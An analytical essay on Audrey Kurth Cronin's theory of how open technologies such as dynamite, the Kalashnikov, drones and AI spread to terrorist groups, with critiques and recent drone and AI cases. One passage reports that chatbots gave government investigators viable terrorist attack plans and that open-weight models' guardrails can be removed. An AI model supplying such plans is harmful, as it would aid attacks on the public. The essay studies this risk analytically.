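# Audrey Kurth Cronin on AI, drones and violent non-state actors

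## Cronin's theory of how lethal technology reaches violent groups

Audrey Kurth Cronin is a scholar of terrorism and military strategy. Her recent work examines how violent non-state actors get new technology. These are people or groups outside government that use organised violence, such as terrorist groups, insurgencies and militias. She argues that drones, smartphones and some simple forms of artificial intelligence are spreading much as dynamite did in the late nineteenth century, through ordinary sale and imitation. She also argues that strategists who learned strategy by studying nuclear weapons are badly placed to notice this spread.

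Cronin is Trustees Professor of Security and Technology at Carnegie Mellon University and directs the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. She moved there from American University. Carnegie Mellon University's *Audrey Kurth Cronin To Lead Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology* (2023) lists earlier posts at the National War College, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and as a terrorism specialist at the Congressional Research Service. She writes for *Foreign Affairs*, *International Security*, *Survival* and major American newspapers. Her best-known book is *How Terrorism Ends* (2009). Her argument about technology comes from a later book, *Power to the People: How Open Technological Innovation Is Arming Tomorrow's Terrorists* (2020), which won the Neave Book Prize.

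### Open and closed technological revolutions

Most specialists hold that terrorists are conservative about weapons and stay with guns and bombs. Cronin wanted to know whether that would last. Good data on terrorist attacks begin around 1970, which is too recent to answer the question, so she went back to the nineteenth century and distinguished two kinds of period.

In a closed technological revolution, states or scientific elites control access to the important new technologies. Nuclear weapons, radar, battleships and jet fighters were expensive and hard to build, and they usually depended on long government programmes. Secrecy rules, security clearances and patents kept outsiders away. The armed forces set the requirements, and progress mostly meant improving what they already had, for example by making aircraft stealthier or warheads smaller.

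In an open technological revolution, the public can buy, use, change and combine the important new technologies. Commercial firms drive their development and want as many customers as possible, so they make their products cheap and easy to experiment with. A person can steer a small drone with a phone without understanding how either device works.

Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, an article for the US Army War College's journal, argues that a period of open technology needs a different vocabulary from a period of closed technology. Experts call closed technologies "dual use" when they have both military and civilian applications. She prefers "multiuse" for open technologies because their users are more varied and include professionals, serious amateurs (whom she calls "prosumers"), hobbyists and ordinary consumers, any of whom may find a use that the inventor never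 considered. Experts also say that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "proliferate", a process that governments try to track. Open technologies "diffuse", as the telegraph, the railway and the motor car did. Governments have no short list of suppliers to watch when a technology diffuses, and much of the novelty comes from combining technologies, as when Hong Kong protesters in 2019 used shortwave radios alongside their smartphones.

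Cronin dates the present open period to 1993 and attributes it to a deliberate choice by the US government. The government had funded the basic research from the 1960s through the 1980s. After the Cold War, it moved research funds and tax incentives from defence to civilian industry and released maturing information technologies to a global market. ARPANET, a government research network, became the Internet. The government had also funded the Global Positioning System and the research behind the smartphone's main components. As this shift took place, she notes, American military theorists were predicting that US-controlled information systems would take most of the guesswork out of war.

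The year is probably a better marker of policy than of the start of open innovation in computing. One of Cronin's own examples of tinkering is the hobbyist customising an Apple I or Apple II, machines from the 1970s. But the episode shows that "open" describes who can get a technology, regardless of who first paid for it. A government can develop a technology under closed conditions and later make it widely available, which matters for one of her two historical cases.

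Cronin sees a precedent for the present in the second half of the nineteenth century, when new magazines explained science to a newly literate public and anyone could order wiring kits, chemicals and explosives by mail or buy them at a hardware store. Alfred Nobel experimented with nitroglycerine in a shed behind the family home in Stockholm. Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic in Bologna, and the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, built their aeroplane in a home workshop in Ohio. By Cronin's reckoning, each of these inventions cost less than $1,000, none came from a government programme, and armies later depended on all of them. She thinks the next big thing in warfare may likewise be "a bunch of little things used by ordinary people in new ways".

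### Lethal empowerment

With her lethal empowerment theory, Cronin tries to predict which new technologies are likely to become popular tools of political violence. Openness alone is not enough to identify them, since the sewing machine also spread. The theory draws on the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea of disruptive innovation, and its core is a list of characteristics in the conclusion of *Power to the People*. Hammes (2020), a retired US Marine and research fellow at the National Defense University, sets out the list in his review, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, as does the physicist Ruth Howes in her review for the American Physical Society (APS).

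Put together, their versions describe a technology that is:

- accessible, cheap and simple to use;
- transportable and concealable;
- effective;
- multi-use, or useful in a wide range of contexts;
- bought off the shelf, and no longer at the cutting edge;
- part of a cluster of emerging technologies that magnify one another's effects;
- symbolically resonant, so that its political effect exceeds its tactical one;
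- open to unexpected uses.

Cronin differs from people who worry mainly about terrorists acquiring cutting-edge weapons. Violent groups seldom have the resources to develop complex technology. According to Stiles's (2023) review of *Power to the People* in *Small Wars Journal*, Cronin argues that they instead buy or steal second-wave or third-wave technology, or find a new use for something old.

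In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a blog post for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), Cronin names three abilities that once required a national army and that small groups can now acquire. They are mobilising people for violence, projecting power (which she also calls reach), and systems integration, which means joining sensors, communications, analysis and weapons so that they work together. Her standard, in the War College article, is "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact", and she does not claim that small groups match armies in these abilities.

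*Roundtable XII-14* (2021), by Law, Avant and colleagues, discusses some of the book's examples. In it, the historian Randall Law introduces three reviews and Cronin replies. The example of mobilisation is the Islamic State, the jihadist group that used social media to help recruit more than 40,000 members worldwide. Cronin thinks small commercial and 3D-printed drones have extended reach, and the example is a group of University of Virginia students who 3D-printed a drone and gave it an Android phone's navigation system. The drone took about thirty hours to make and cost less than $2,500, and the design could carry a letter or an explosive.

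The political scientist Jennifer Spindel, one of the three reviewers, doubts that mobilisation has become so easy. Social media give every group a global audience but also more competition for that audience's attention. She cites a case from Cronin's book, a young woman called "Alex" with whom an Islamic State recruiter reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype. If each recruit takes that much time, Spindel observes, digital tools won't necessarily sharply increase the number of people who join.

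Soon after the book came out, Cronin applied the idea of reach to assassination. On 3 January 2020 a US drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who led the Quds Force. In *The Age of Open Assassination*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Cronin (2020) called the killing satisfying revenge but bad strategy. She argues that states banned assassination largely because it favours the weak, since a minor power or militia that cannot win a war can still kill a minister. The ban therefore protects strong states most, and the United States had openly weakened it just as quadcopters, facial recognition, smartphones and small satellites were making individuals easier to find and reach. Her argument about the norm is persuasive, but her evidence about technology is thinner, at least for non-state groups. The recent killings and attempts she lists were carried out by states or their agents,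 and several involved polonium or nerve agents, which are among the most closed technologies.

### Dynamite

Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, intending it for construction and industry. Its active ingredient, nitroglycerine, was powerful but dangerously unstable. Nobel made it safe to handle, and his blasting cap used a second explosive, mercury fulminate, to set it off on demand.

Nobel patented dynamite and built factories around the world, but he lost control of it as rivals mixed nitroglycerine with other stabilisers and sold the result. Boyd Brown, a criminologist who reviewed the historical chapters for the roundtable, quotes Cronin's count of as many as 125 varieties. In Oregon, dynamite cost thirty-six cents a pound. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that railways and mines wanted, even after a run of accidents and attacks.

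Armies showed little interest in dynamite because their priority was long-range artillery, and it was too shattering and unstable for that. Others perfected the small bomb: the Russian revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will"), who assassinated Tsar Alexander II in 1881; the Irish republicans of Clan na Gael; and the international anarchist movement. New undersea telegraph cables carried news of each "dynamiting" to mass-market papers, which printed it in graphic detail. Hammes describes a loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism and the recruits carried out more bombings, with better tactics.

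Cronin's team compiled databases that record dynamite bombings in 52 countries. Hammes writes that the vast majority of the 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles writes that most attacks in Europe took place within 200 miles of one. We would expect this pattern if the supply of explosives shaped violence, and it is the best quantitative evidence for Cronin's theory. But it isn't proof, because explosives factories served mines, railways and industrial districts, where a movement that recruited discontented workers would have been active anyway.

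In her reply to the roundtable, Cronin names three other explosives, guncotton, ballistite and gelignite, and says the book examines why each failed to spread as dynamite did. Ballistite, another of Nobel's inventions, is the easiest to reconcile with her list. It was a propellant that made rapid-fire artillery possible, and its natural customers were armies. Guncotton, which is cotton treated with acid, had a bad record of accidents in manufacture. Gelignite is harder to explain, because it was a blasting explosive for the same mines and quarries and was very like dynamite on most of the listed characteristics. Dynamite's advantages over it were a head start and a famous name. If those explain the difference, then timing and symbolism mattered more than the physical properties at the top of the list.

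### The Kalashnikov

The second case is the AK-47, the assault rifle that Mikhail Kalashnikov designed for the Soviet army. It was shorter and lighter than comparable rifles and had machine-made, interchangeable parts. A conscript could quickly learn to strip and reassemble it.

The Kalashnikov was not an open technology at first. Stalin kept it secret because he thought it gave Soviet forces an advantage. The army adopted the rifle at the end of the 1940s, but Moscow would not export it even to North Korea, which it was arming in other ways during the Korean War. The secret came out in 1956, when newspapers around the world printed a photograph of an insurgent holding one during the Hungarian uprising. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then used the rifle to win allies and as a means of payment, since the rouble had no value abroad. Kalashnikovs became, in Cronin's phrase, "a form of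 global Soviet currency". China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany built factories, and Yugoslavia copied the weapon without permission. The rifles then spread through legal and illegal markets, and insurgents eventually used them against some of the governments that had made them.

Law, introducing the roundtable, groups the AK-47 with dynamite as a product of open revolutions, while Stiles reports that Cronin treats the rifle's development as closed. The most sensible reading is that it started closed and a government opened it, as Washington later did with the Internet. If so, the case still supports her claim about what happens once a weapon is cheap and widespread. It gives less support to the idea that such weapons come from tinkerers and open markets, because the Kalashnikov came out of a state arms programme and states built the factories that spread it.

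Cronin assesses the rifle's effect on war using the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic dataset on armed conflict. Rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. She cautions that the rifle is not the only reason, and claims only that its growing availability "seems to be an important element". Even this is hard to establish from two percentages. The later period begins six years before the rifle left Soviet hands, and it includes the collapse of the European empires and decades of superpower funding for insurgents, either of which could have raised the rebels' win rate by itself.

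### What two successes can show

Deborah Avant, a political scientist at the University of Denver, asked in her review why the book studies these two innovations and not others, "say other types of small arms". She called this a quibble, but it is a more serious problem for a theory meant to forecast, because studying only successful innovations cannot show which of their many shared traits mattered.

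Cronin replied that she wanted to explain why two "standout" weapons had such outsized effects when better ones did not, rather than to sample all lethal technologies. She said no other firearm compares with the Kalashnikov, which has spread five to ten times as widely as the American M-16, the next most common family of rifles. A journalist estimated in the mid-2000s that it kills a quarter of a million people a year, and it appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah. She added that the book does discuss revolvers, Winchesters, machine guns and the explosives that failed.

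That is a good defence of the book as history, and the failed explosives do give her some basis for comparison. But the forecast also needs examples of technologies that met the criteria and that violent groups ignored, because only those would show how often the list raises a false alarm. Avant's other objection suggests that this happens very often, since low cost, ease of use, portability and the rest also make a technology useful to everyone else, from climate activists to the programmers who wrote apps to contain Covid-19. The list can narrow the search for technologies that violent groups might adopt, but it can't show how likely they are to adopt any one of them.

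The Kalashnikov also fits the list less well than dynamite does. A rifle is hard to hide under a coat, and it is multi-use only if that means useful in many kinds of fighting. Matthew Ormsbee, a US Air Force captain, makes a related objection in his review of *Power to the People* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He finds it "a significant leap" from Cronin's precedents, a blasting explosive and a weapon made to kill, to social media, 3D printers and civilian drones. The objection seems weakest for drones, which can carry a weapon, and strongest for social media, where the harm depends on other people's decisions.

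Law, who otherwise admires the book, regrets its use of the political scientist David Rapoport's "four waves" model. Rapoport divides modern terrorism into anarchist, anti-colonial, New Left and religious phases, and Cronin matches technologies to them, with dynamite in the first. Law objects that the model barely acknowledges the French Revolution and leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, that of the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and complicit officials after the American Civil War. He thinks Cronin's framework does not much depend on the model, but the omission may weaken her argument more than he allows. Lynching needed no new explosive, so that campaign could proceed without dynamite in the same decades that others were using it. Cronin herself traces "propaganda of the deed", the doctrine that violent acts spread ideas better than words do, to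 an Italian revolutionary writing in 1857, ten years before Nobel patented dynamite. Dynamite suited that doctrine extremely well, but the FFI post goes further and calls new technologies like dynamite "responsible for the birth of modern terrorism", which is too strong.

Hammes is the most favourable of the reviewers with a military background. He judges that the list accurately reflects the record of the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries and is a helpful guide to what terrorists may do next. His own examples give it some independent support because they go beyond Cronin's two main cases. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali clansmen used handheld radios, cell phones and runners to mass whole neighbourhoods against a US raid. In the 2000s, insurgents set off roadside bombs with phones and garage-door openers. All of that equipment was cheap, ordinary and some way behind the cutting edge.

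The theory is easier to defend as an explanation of which tools become popular than of which attacks do the most damage. The book discusses the hijacked airliners of 11 September 2001 as a case of innovation, but an airliner is neither cheap nor easy to conceal. Few groups have managed to repeat that attack, whereas thousands of people could copy a dynamite bomb.

Howes, in the APS review, found the conclusion the weakest part of the book because Cronin does not make a strong case that terrorists can launch the attacks she fears. Cronin concedes part of this in the FFI post, where she writes that most attacks still rely on familiar tools, along with vehicles and knives. Spindel also questions the symbolism, since dynamite and the AK-47 made vivid images but a terrorist holding up a smartphone looks like billions of other people.

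## Drones, from the Islamic State to Ukraine

Cronin has written about two very different kinds of drone. She objects on strategic grounds to large armed drones, such as the American Predator and Reaper, which a government can fly by satellite from another continent. She also worries that anyone can buy a small drone from a shop.

### Large drones in the hands of states

In 2013, when the United States was using armed drones to kill suspected al-Qaeda members in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, Cronin criticised the campaign in "Why Drones Fail", an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. She accepted that the strikes killed militants and could protect Americans in the short term, but argued that the United States had started to base its strategy on a useful tactic. She thought the strikes were not bringing al-Qaeda's defeat any closer, and might be turning insurgents with local grievances into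 sworn enemies of the United States.

That argument does not depend on who else can buy a drone. *Power to the People* discusses large military drones mostly as a contrast to small commercial ones. Its table of contents lists the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk under "Sustaining Technologies", Christensen's term for innovations that make an established organisation better at what it already does. Small commercial drones are disruptive in his sense, because they give newcomers an ability they did not have. Avant objected that the book neglects what technology does for malevolent states. Cronin answered, in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, that the book cites a large literature on state drone strikes, including her own work, but that assessing states was not its main purpose.

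### Small drones in private hands

In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with remote-controlled aircraft carrying explosives. Brown raised the case in his review, and Cronin conceded that small armed drones are "not that new, after all".

The plot is weaker evidence about drones than it first seems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ashland Man Sentenced for Plotting Attack on Pentagon and U.S. Capitol* (2012), the men Ferdaus took for al-Qaeda were undercover FBI employees. They supplied the explosives, watched him closely and told him more than 25 times that he could back out. The devices never endangered the public. A judge sentenced Ferdaus to 17 years in prison. He could order an aircraft from an ordinary distributor, but he needed someone else to provide the explosives, whereas an anarchist in the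 1880s could buy dynamite at a hardware store.

The Islamic State is a much stronger case, and Cronin relies on it more. In her reply to the roundtable, she calls it the most innovative terrorist group until 2019 in its use of accessible digital technologies, mainly social media and armed quadcopters. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State and Drones* (2018), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a "first" in October 2016, when a drone with a hidden explosive killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017, the group released a video of modified quadcopters dropping munitions on its enemies with fair accuracy. Hammes reports 70 drone missions in one 24-hour period that year. The drones almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving, and the soldiers could fire back only with small arms.

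The drone campaign peaked in the spring of 2017 and then declined with the rest of the group's power, perhaps because of how it was organised. In *The Islamic State Drone Program*, Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage describe a highly centralised programme with established structures for training, acquisition and modification. The group used consumer drones but ran them much as a small air force would, which is easier while holding territory. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage also argue that the group innovated mainly in using drones for propaganda. If they are right, the case supports Cronin's claims about symbolism and mobilisation more than her claims about reach.

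Brown's other example is the attack of 14 September 2019 on Saudi Aramco's oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. He attributes it to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, which claimed responsibility. But Reuters' *U.N. investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack* (2020) reported that UN sanctions monitors had concluded otherwise. *U.N. Report*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), quotes their reason, that the weapons lacked the range to reach the plants from Houthi territory. The United States, European powers and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it.

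If the UN monitors were right, the attack probably was not carried out by a non-state group. Even if the Houthis had launched it, state backing would weaken the example, because a group that receives weapons from a government has not gained them through open markets. Hammes's example of Ukrainian separatists has a milder form of the same problem. He credits them with using small drones to destroy hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition at four depots between 2015 and 2017, but Russia was supporting them.

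### Ukraine's system in four steps

Ukraine is a state with an army and powerful allies, so it falls outside the main subject of *Power to the People*. But Cronin describes Ukraine's tools in the terms of her lethal empowerment theory, as "simple to use, multi-use, and off the shelf". The fullest account is her essay *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation*, which the defence website War on the Rocks published on 25 August 2023, during Ukraine's counteroffensive. She divides the Ukrainian system into four steps.

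Ukraine first collects data from civilians, satellites and drones. In the first month of the invasion, 260,000 people used the government's Diia app to report Russian activity, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation. They could send a chatbot a photograph or video with its location, or a few lines of text. Private companies supplied satellite images, which helped Ukraine follow a forty-mile Russian column heading for Kyiv in February 2022. By May 2022 Ukraine had given its units 6,000 commercial drones for surveillance. A year later the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month.

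The second step is to connect the data to the people who need it. Military units used terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Ukraine also had hundreds of mobile and internet providers, whose equipment ranged from fixed towers to improvised wireless hotspots. Cronin considers this decentralisation more important than any single network, because it allowed communications to continue under heavy Russian shelling.

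Artificial intelligence is used in the third step, analysis. Chatbots helped to authenticate and prioritise citizens' reports. Facial recognition software from Clearview AI let soldiers compare a face with two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network. MetaConstellation, from the data company Palantir, combined satellite images to show where Russian forces were moving. Cronin writes that Ukrainian forces were also "likely" using Primer's language software to transcribe and summarise Russian radio traffic. All of these tools do narrow jobs, such as matching, sorting and transcribing, and people make the decisions.

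Finally, Ukraine acts on the analysis. Its Delta system shows intelligence reports, video and the positions of Russian units on a shared map. By November 2022, Cronin writes, Delta had been credited with destroying at least 1,500 targets. Another program, GIS Arta, lets soldiers share a target's coordinates and choose a mortar, artillery piece or drone to hit it. Twist Robotics, a company in Lviv, makes AI software that keeps an armed drone on course when the enemy jams its signals.

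Cronin describes how Molfar, an open-source intelligence company, worked with volunteers to study images from journalists' Telegram channels. They compared the images with Google's maps and street photographs and located a Russian brigade's base in eastern Donetsk in two and a half hours. A month later Ukraine struck the base with a rocket system supplied by the United States. The company and its volunteers found the base using public images, but the weapon that hit it came from a conventional arms programme.

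Cronin concluded that the combination of commercial and military technologies mattered more than any one weapon. Ukrainian conscripts could link them into a working system faster than Russian soldiers could. She advised the West to put its attention and money into that strength, for example through Brave1, the portal that Ukraine opened in April 2023 to bring companies and the military together. She opposed expecting conscripts to master Western combined-arms tactics quickly and then sacrificing them against a dug-in enemy with three times Ukraine's population. She warned that heavy losses would weaken the public will and foreign support on which Ukraine depended.

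The figures show how widely Ukrainians used these tools, but they are poor evidence of how much the tools achieved. The Diia figure is the number of people who sent reports, and many of the reports may have been useless or duplicates. We also don't know how many of Delta's 1,500 targets Ukrainian gunners would have found without the system.

### How far drones changed the war

*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, covers the war in Ukraine from February 2022 to August 2023, almost exactly the period Cronin was writing about. It concludes that drones transformed the battlefield but were not disruptive enough to count as a revolution. Most drones still had human pilots, had only local effects and were not broadly networked. Both sides claimed to use AI to improve their drones' aim, but CNAS judged that its use was probably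 limited.

Some of CNAS's findings support Cronin. CNAS found that surveillance and targeting mattered more than drone strikes, and that drones worked best as part of a team. It describes "stacks", in which several operators coordinate different drones through battle software, ordinary military communications or commercial apps. These are still combinations, though looser than the interlinked national system in Cronin's essay. Cronin says little about conventional firepower, but CNAS found that artillery could deliver far more of it than large numbers of small drones. The most valuable combination included artillery, which drones made more accurate.

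CNAS's findings on imitation are harder to reconcile with her advice. Ukraine pioneered attacks with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small racing aircraft that a pilot steers through a video feed. Russia soon copied the tactic and used it against Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Volunteers on both sides bought, modified and built drones and trained pilots. Cronin had noticed Russian copying too, but she thought commanders sometimes suppressed it and that Russia lacked a mobilised, tech-savvy population. CNAS found that Russian forces followed Ukraine quickly, "to a surprising degree" given their defence ministry's reluctance to embrace private technology.

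Cronin's own theory predicts this. If anyone can buy a technology, the enemy can too, so an advantage built on it will be short unless the side that gained it keeps innovating. Russia kept a more durable lead in military surveillance and strike drones because they use closed technology that Ukraine could not get so easily.

Cronin's advice to avoid attrition looks partly right. CNAS found that drones made it difficult to gather troops, surprise the enemy and attack, which supports her opposition to frontal assaults. But fast innovation did not let either side avoid attrition. An army that loses 10,000 drones a month is fighting a war of attrition with machines, and both sides chose to replace cheap drones instead of paying to protect them from jamming. *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War* (Ahmad and Clarke, 2026) describes drones as "mass-produced tools of attrition". This kind of attrition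 can spare soldiers, which was Cronin's main concern, but it favors whichever side can manufacture more drones.

The debate over whether drones have revolutionized war is older than these reports. Calcara and Gilli (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, treat drones as part of a long contest in air warfare between hiding and finding. CNAS says that more autonomous and better-connected drones might eventually bring a revolution. Its evidence for ranking artillery above drones ends in August 2023, so the ranking does not settle the question for later years. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *One-way attack drones*, put more weight on access, arguing that commercial manufacturing, precision guidance and advances in AI have "democratized" accurate strikes for both armies and militant groups.

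Ukraine's most famous drone operation, Operation Spider's Web, took place in June 2025, after CNAS's report. Ukraine smuggled more than 100 cheap drones into Russia and used them against several airbases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine put Russia's losses at $7 billion. The drones used commercial autopilot software, and AI helped them find their targets. Less than two weeks later, Israel opened its attack on Iran partly with small drones that its agents had hidden there.

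Writers disagree about what these operations mean for terrorism. The Conversation's *High-tech drones are changing warfare* calls them "strikingly simple and inexpensive" and warns that extremists could repurpose the same technology. Poznansky and Sand (2025), in *Spectacular Drone Strikes and the Future Sanctuary of the U.S. Homeland*, think they were complex. Spider's Web took a year and a half, detailed intelligence and a smuggling operation, and Ukraine reportedly trained the targeting software on retired bombers in its own aviation museums. Israel's intelligence service prepared its operation for several years. Poznansky and Sand compare both operations to the most damaging cyberattacks, which capable states still largely carry out even though simple hacking tools are everywhere. Such an attack is also hard to repeat once the victim knows the method.

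Poznansky and Sand have the stronger argument. Buying drones is a small part of an operation that takes eighteen months of secret work. Spider's Web is good evidence for Cronin's view that the combination matters more than the weapon, but poor evidence that small groups will soon do something similar. The hardest parts of that combination were organisation and intelligence, which can't be bought off the shelf as drones can.

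### What a small group could copy

A small group could reproduce parts of the Ukrainian system by flying a surveillance drone, reading public social media and passing messages by phone. It would not need a national map of the battlefield, because in Cronin's terms it only has to be "good enough to kill". But it would have no equivalent of the 260,000 people who sent reports through Diia. Those people wanted their army to win, while people who see a terrorist cell at work are more likely to call the police than to help it.

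A terrorist group would also lack friendly companies. Starlink is a difficult example for Cronin's theory, because SpaceX tried to stop Ukraine from using the service for offensive military purposes even though Ukraine was defending itself with Western support. Cronin notes that Ukrainian ground forces reported only minor disruptions, but SpaceX was trying to keep an army online while refusing one use of the connection, which is hard to do. A company that discovered a terrorist group among its customers could close the account entirely. The group's best protection would be to stay unnoticed, which becomes harder as it grows.

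Spindel observes in the roundtable that drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI sent their location to the company every time they took off, whereas Nobel did not collect information on the people who used his dynamite. In April 2017 DJI deactivated its drones in parts of Iraq and Syria, at about the time the Islamic State's campaign peaked. It is impossible to say how much this contributed to the campaign's decline, because the group was also losing the battle for Mosul.

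In her book, Cronin calls this kind of dependence "the new feudalism". Companies in effect lend us the products we buy, because they keep control of the software inside. She presents this as a danger to consumers, but it also weakens her comparison with dynamite. A drone whose owner can replace its software fits her definition of an open technology well, but a satellite service fits it badly because the company still decides whether the terminal works after the customer has bought it.

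Copying could still happen. In the 2023 essay Cronin warned that some of those watching Ukraine, "from individual criminals to authoritarian regimes", would turn open technologies against innocent targets. By April 2026, according to Horowitz and Kahn, groups aligned with Iran were already using FPV drones against American forces in the Middle East. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute in Australia, examine the threat from domestic extremists.

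Analysts in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) say the jihadist movement is too fractured to mount another operation as sophisticated as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they name drones among the technologies that could act as "force multipliers". How much drones add will depend on what a group already has. The groups Horowitz and Kahn describe are aligned with a state that makes its own drones. The Islamic State built its drone force from consumer products, but at the time it governed cities and had an army in the field.

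## Artificial intelligence in the hands of violent groups

Ukraine used AI mostly for narrow tasks. Cronin seems to have had such tools in mind when she first wrote about AI and terrorism, because the public did not yet have chatbots that could answer almost any question. Violent groups now use those chatbots, and some of their supporters are interested in models they can run privately.

### What Cronin said before ChatGPT

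In her August 2020 War College article, Cronin listed "simple forms of artificial intelligence accessible to all" among the products of the present open period, along with drones, gene-editing tools and 3D printing. She contrasted the Manhattan Project, a secret government programme, with AI research, which private companies now led. She put companies such as Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, ten years ahead of the Pentagon. She warned that American companies could accidentally set off an arms race without clear ethical principles and restraints.

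In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Spindel reports Cronin's view in *Power to the People* that violent non-state actors were unlikely to obtain or adopt "full" artificial intelligence, but that they were already using autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and would continue to. An autonomous system carries out some or all of its task without a person steering it, such as a drone flying a programmed route. Spindel inferred that these groups would need some technical knowledge but would know less than the states and companies that develop the tools.

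Cronin made all these statements before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Her 2023 essay on Ukraine came later, but it deals with an army's use of AI. Her claim that companies lead AI research has held up well. The prediction about "full" AI is harder to judge because the term could mean either a machine with the whole range of human abilities or the best systems on the market. No violent group is known to have the first, but members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, have been using some of the second.

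### Hosted chatbots and open-weight models

Today's AI has features of both Cronin's open and closed categories. Companies spend enormous sums on training the strongest models, keep them on their own computers and restrict access to some of them. In those respects the models resemble the closed technologies of the twentieth century, except that companies control them instead of governments. Yet anyone with a phone can use most of the leading chatbots, often for free. These chatbots have much in common with Ukraine's Starlink terminals, since the customer can't alter the model and the company can keep a record of the conversation or close the account.

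This control has not kept violent groups out. *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), by MCAC, a security centre in Maryland, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek among Boko Haram's tools. Companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the chatbots do not always refuse. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. The test did not show whether a would-be terrorist could have carried out the plans.

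Open-weight models fit Cronin's definition of an open technology much better. Users can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own hardware, change it and combine it with other software. The developer can't recall a copy or see what its owner asks. A sophisticated user can also remove the guardrails permanently, as the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke point out in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026).

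Many such models are available. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face was hosting 368,944 text-generation models and more than 100,000 text-to-image models on 26 May 2026. These totals exaggerate the choice, since many of the models are variants of one another, but they show that a government could achieve little by watching a few suppliers.

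Experts differ on how good the models are. CSIS thinks the newest are probably not far behind those of the large AI companies, whereas Broekaert and Clarke describe locally run models as often significantly less powerful. Both could be right, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders but need far more computing power than a laptop has. A small group that wanted one would probably have to rent the hardware, which would make it dependent on a company again.

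The way companies make these models fits Cronin's history less well. Her nineteenth-century inventors worked at home, but nobody trains a leading AI model that way. The Kalashnikov is a closer precedent, since it was also developed under closed conditions. A model can spread even more easily than the rifle did, because it can be copied without a factory.

### An open-weight model and the lethal empowerment criteria

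For a more detailed test, the table applies Cronin's list of characteristics to one example, a version of Qwen small enough to run on a good laptop. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The verdicts are not Cronin's, and her list is older than the model.

| Characteristic | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Yes | Anyone with an internet connection can download it. |
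| Cheap | Yes | The model is free, though a good laptop is not. |
| Simple to use | Partly | Setting it up takes more effort than opening a chatbot in a browser. |
| Transportable | Yes | It fits on a portable drive and works offline. |
| Concealable | Yes | No AI company receives the user's questions, although police can still seize the laptop. |
| Effective | Doubtful | It produces text and code, and people must still carry out the attack. |
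| Multi-use | Yes | The same model can translate, write code and answer questions. |
| Off the shelf and behind the cutting edge | Yes | It is a finished product, and much stronger models exist. |
| Part of a cluster | Yes | Users can combine it with drones, 3D printers and image-recognition software. |
| Symbolically resonant | No | A computer file has no recognisable image to put on a flag. |
| Open to unexpected uses | Yes | The developer does not decide what people ask it to do. |

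A language model meets most of the criteria, but so would a spreadsheet program, and it is doubtful that the model meets the most important one. Law, introducing the roundtable, counts AI among the twenty-first-century equivalents of dynamite. But dynamite did the damage itself, while a language model can only help someone who has a weapon or is trying to make one, and the help is worth little to someone without the practical skill to use it.

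The Islamic State's car bombs show how much that skill matters. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the group made them more lethal through years of trial and error. The bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had been killed. Much of what those engineers knew came from practice, and the group lost it when they died.

A chatbot might replace some of that experience because, unlike a printed manual, it can answer follow-up questions. CSIS notes that AI can suggest ideas and advise users on how to overcome problems. This could significantly help someone working alone. But AI does not provide materials or trustworthy accomplices, and a user with little experience may not notice when its advice is wrong.

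### Islamic State supporters

Broekaert and Clarke studied the Islamic State's official media and the networks of supporters around it. For their research on attack planning, they searched the channels of the group's main server on Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform, in five languages. They did not include private chats.

Islamic State supporters were first seen using generative AI around 2023, to make propaganda images. That August, an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet published basic security advice for people using ChatGPT. After the group attacked Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters argued over whether they could use a technology trained on unbelievers' data. The presenter's face was blurred in later videos, apparently to respect a religious prohibition on creating images of living beings.

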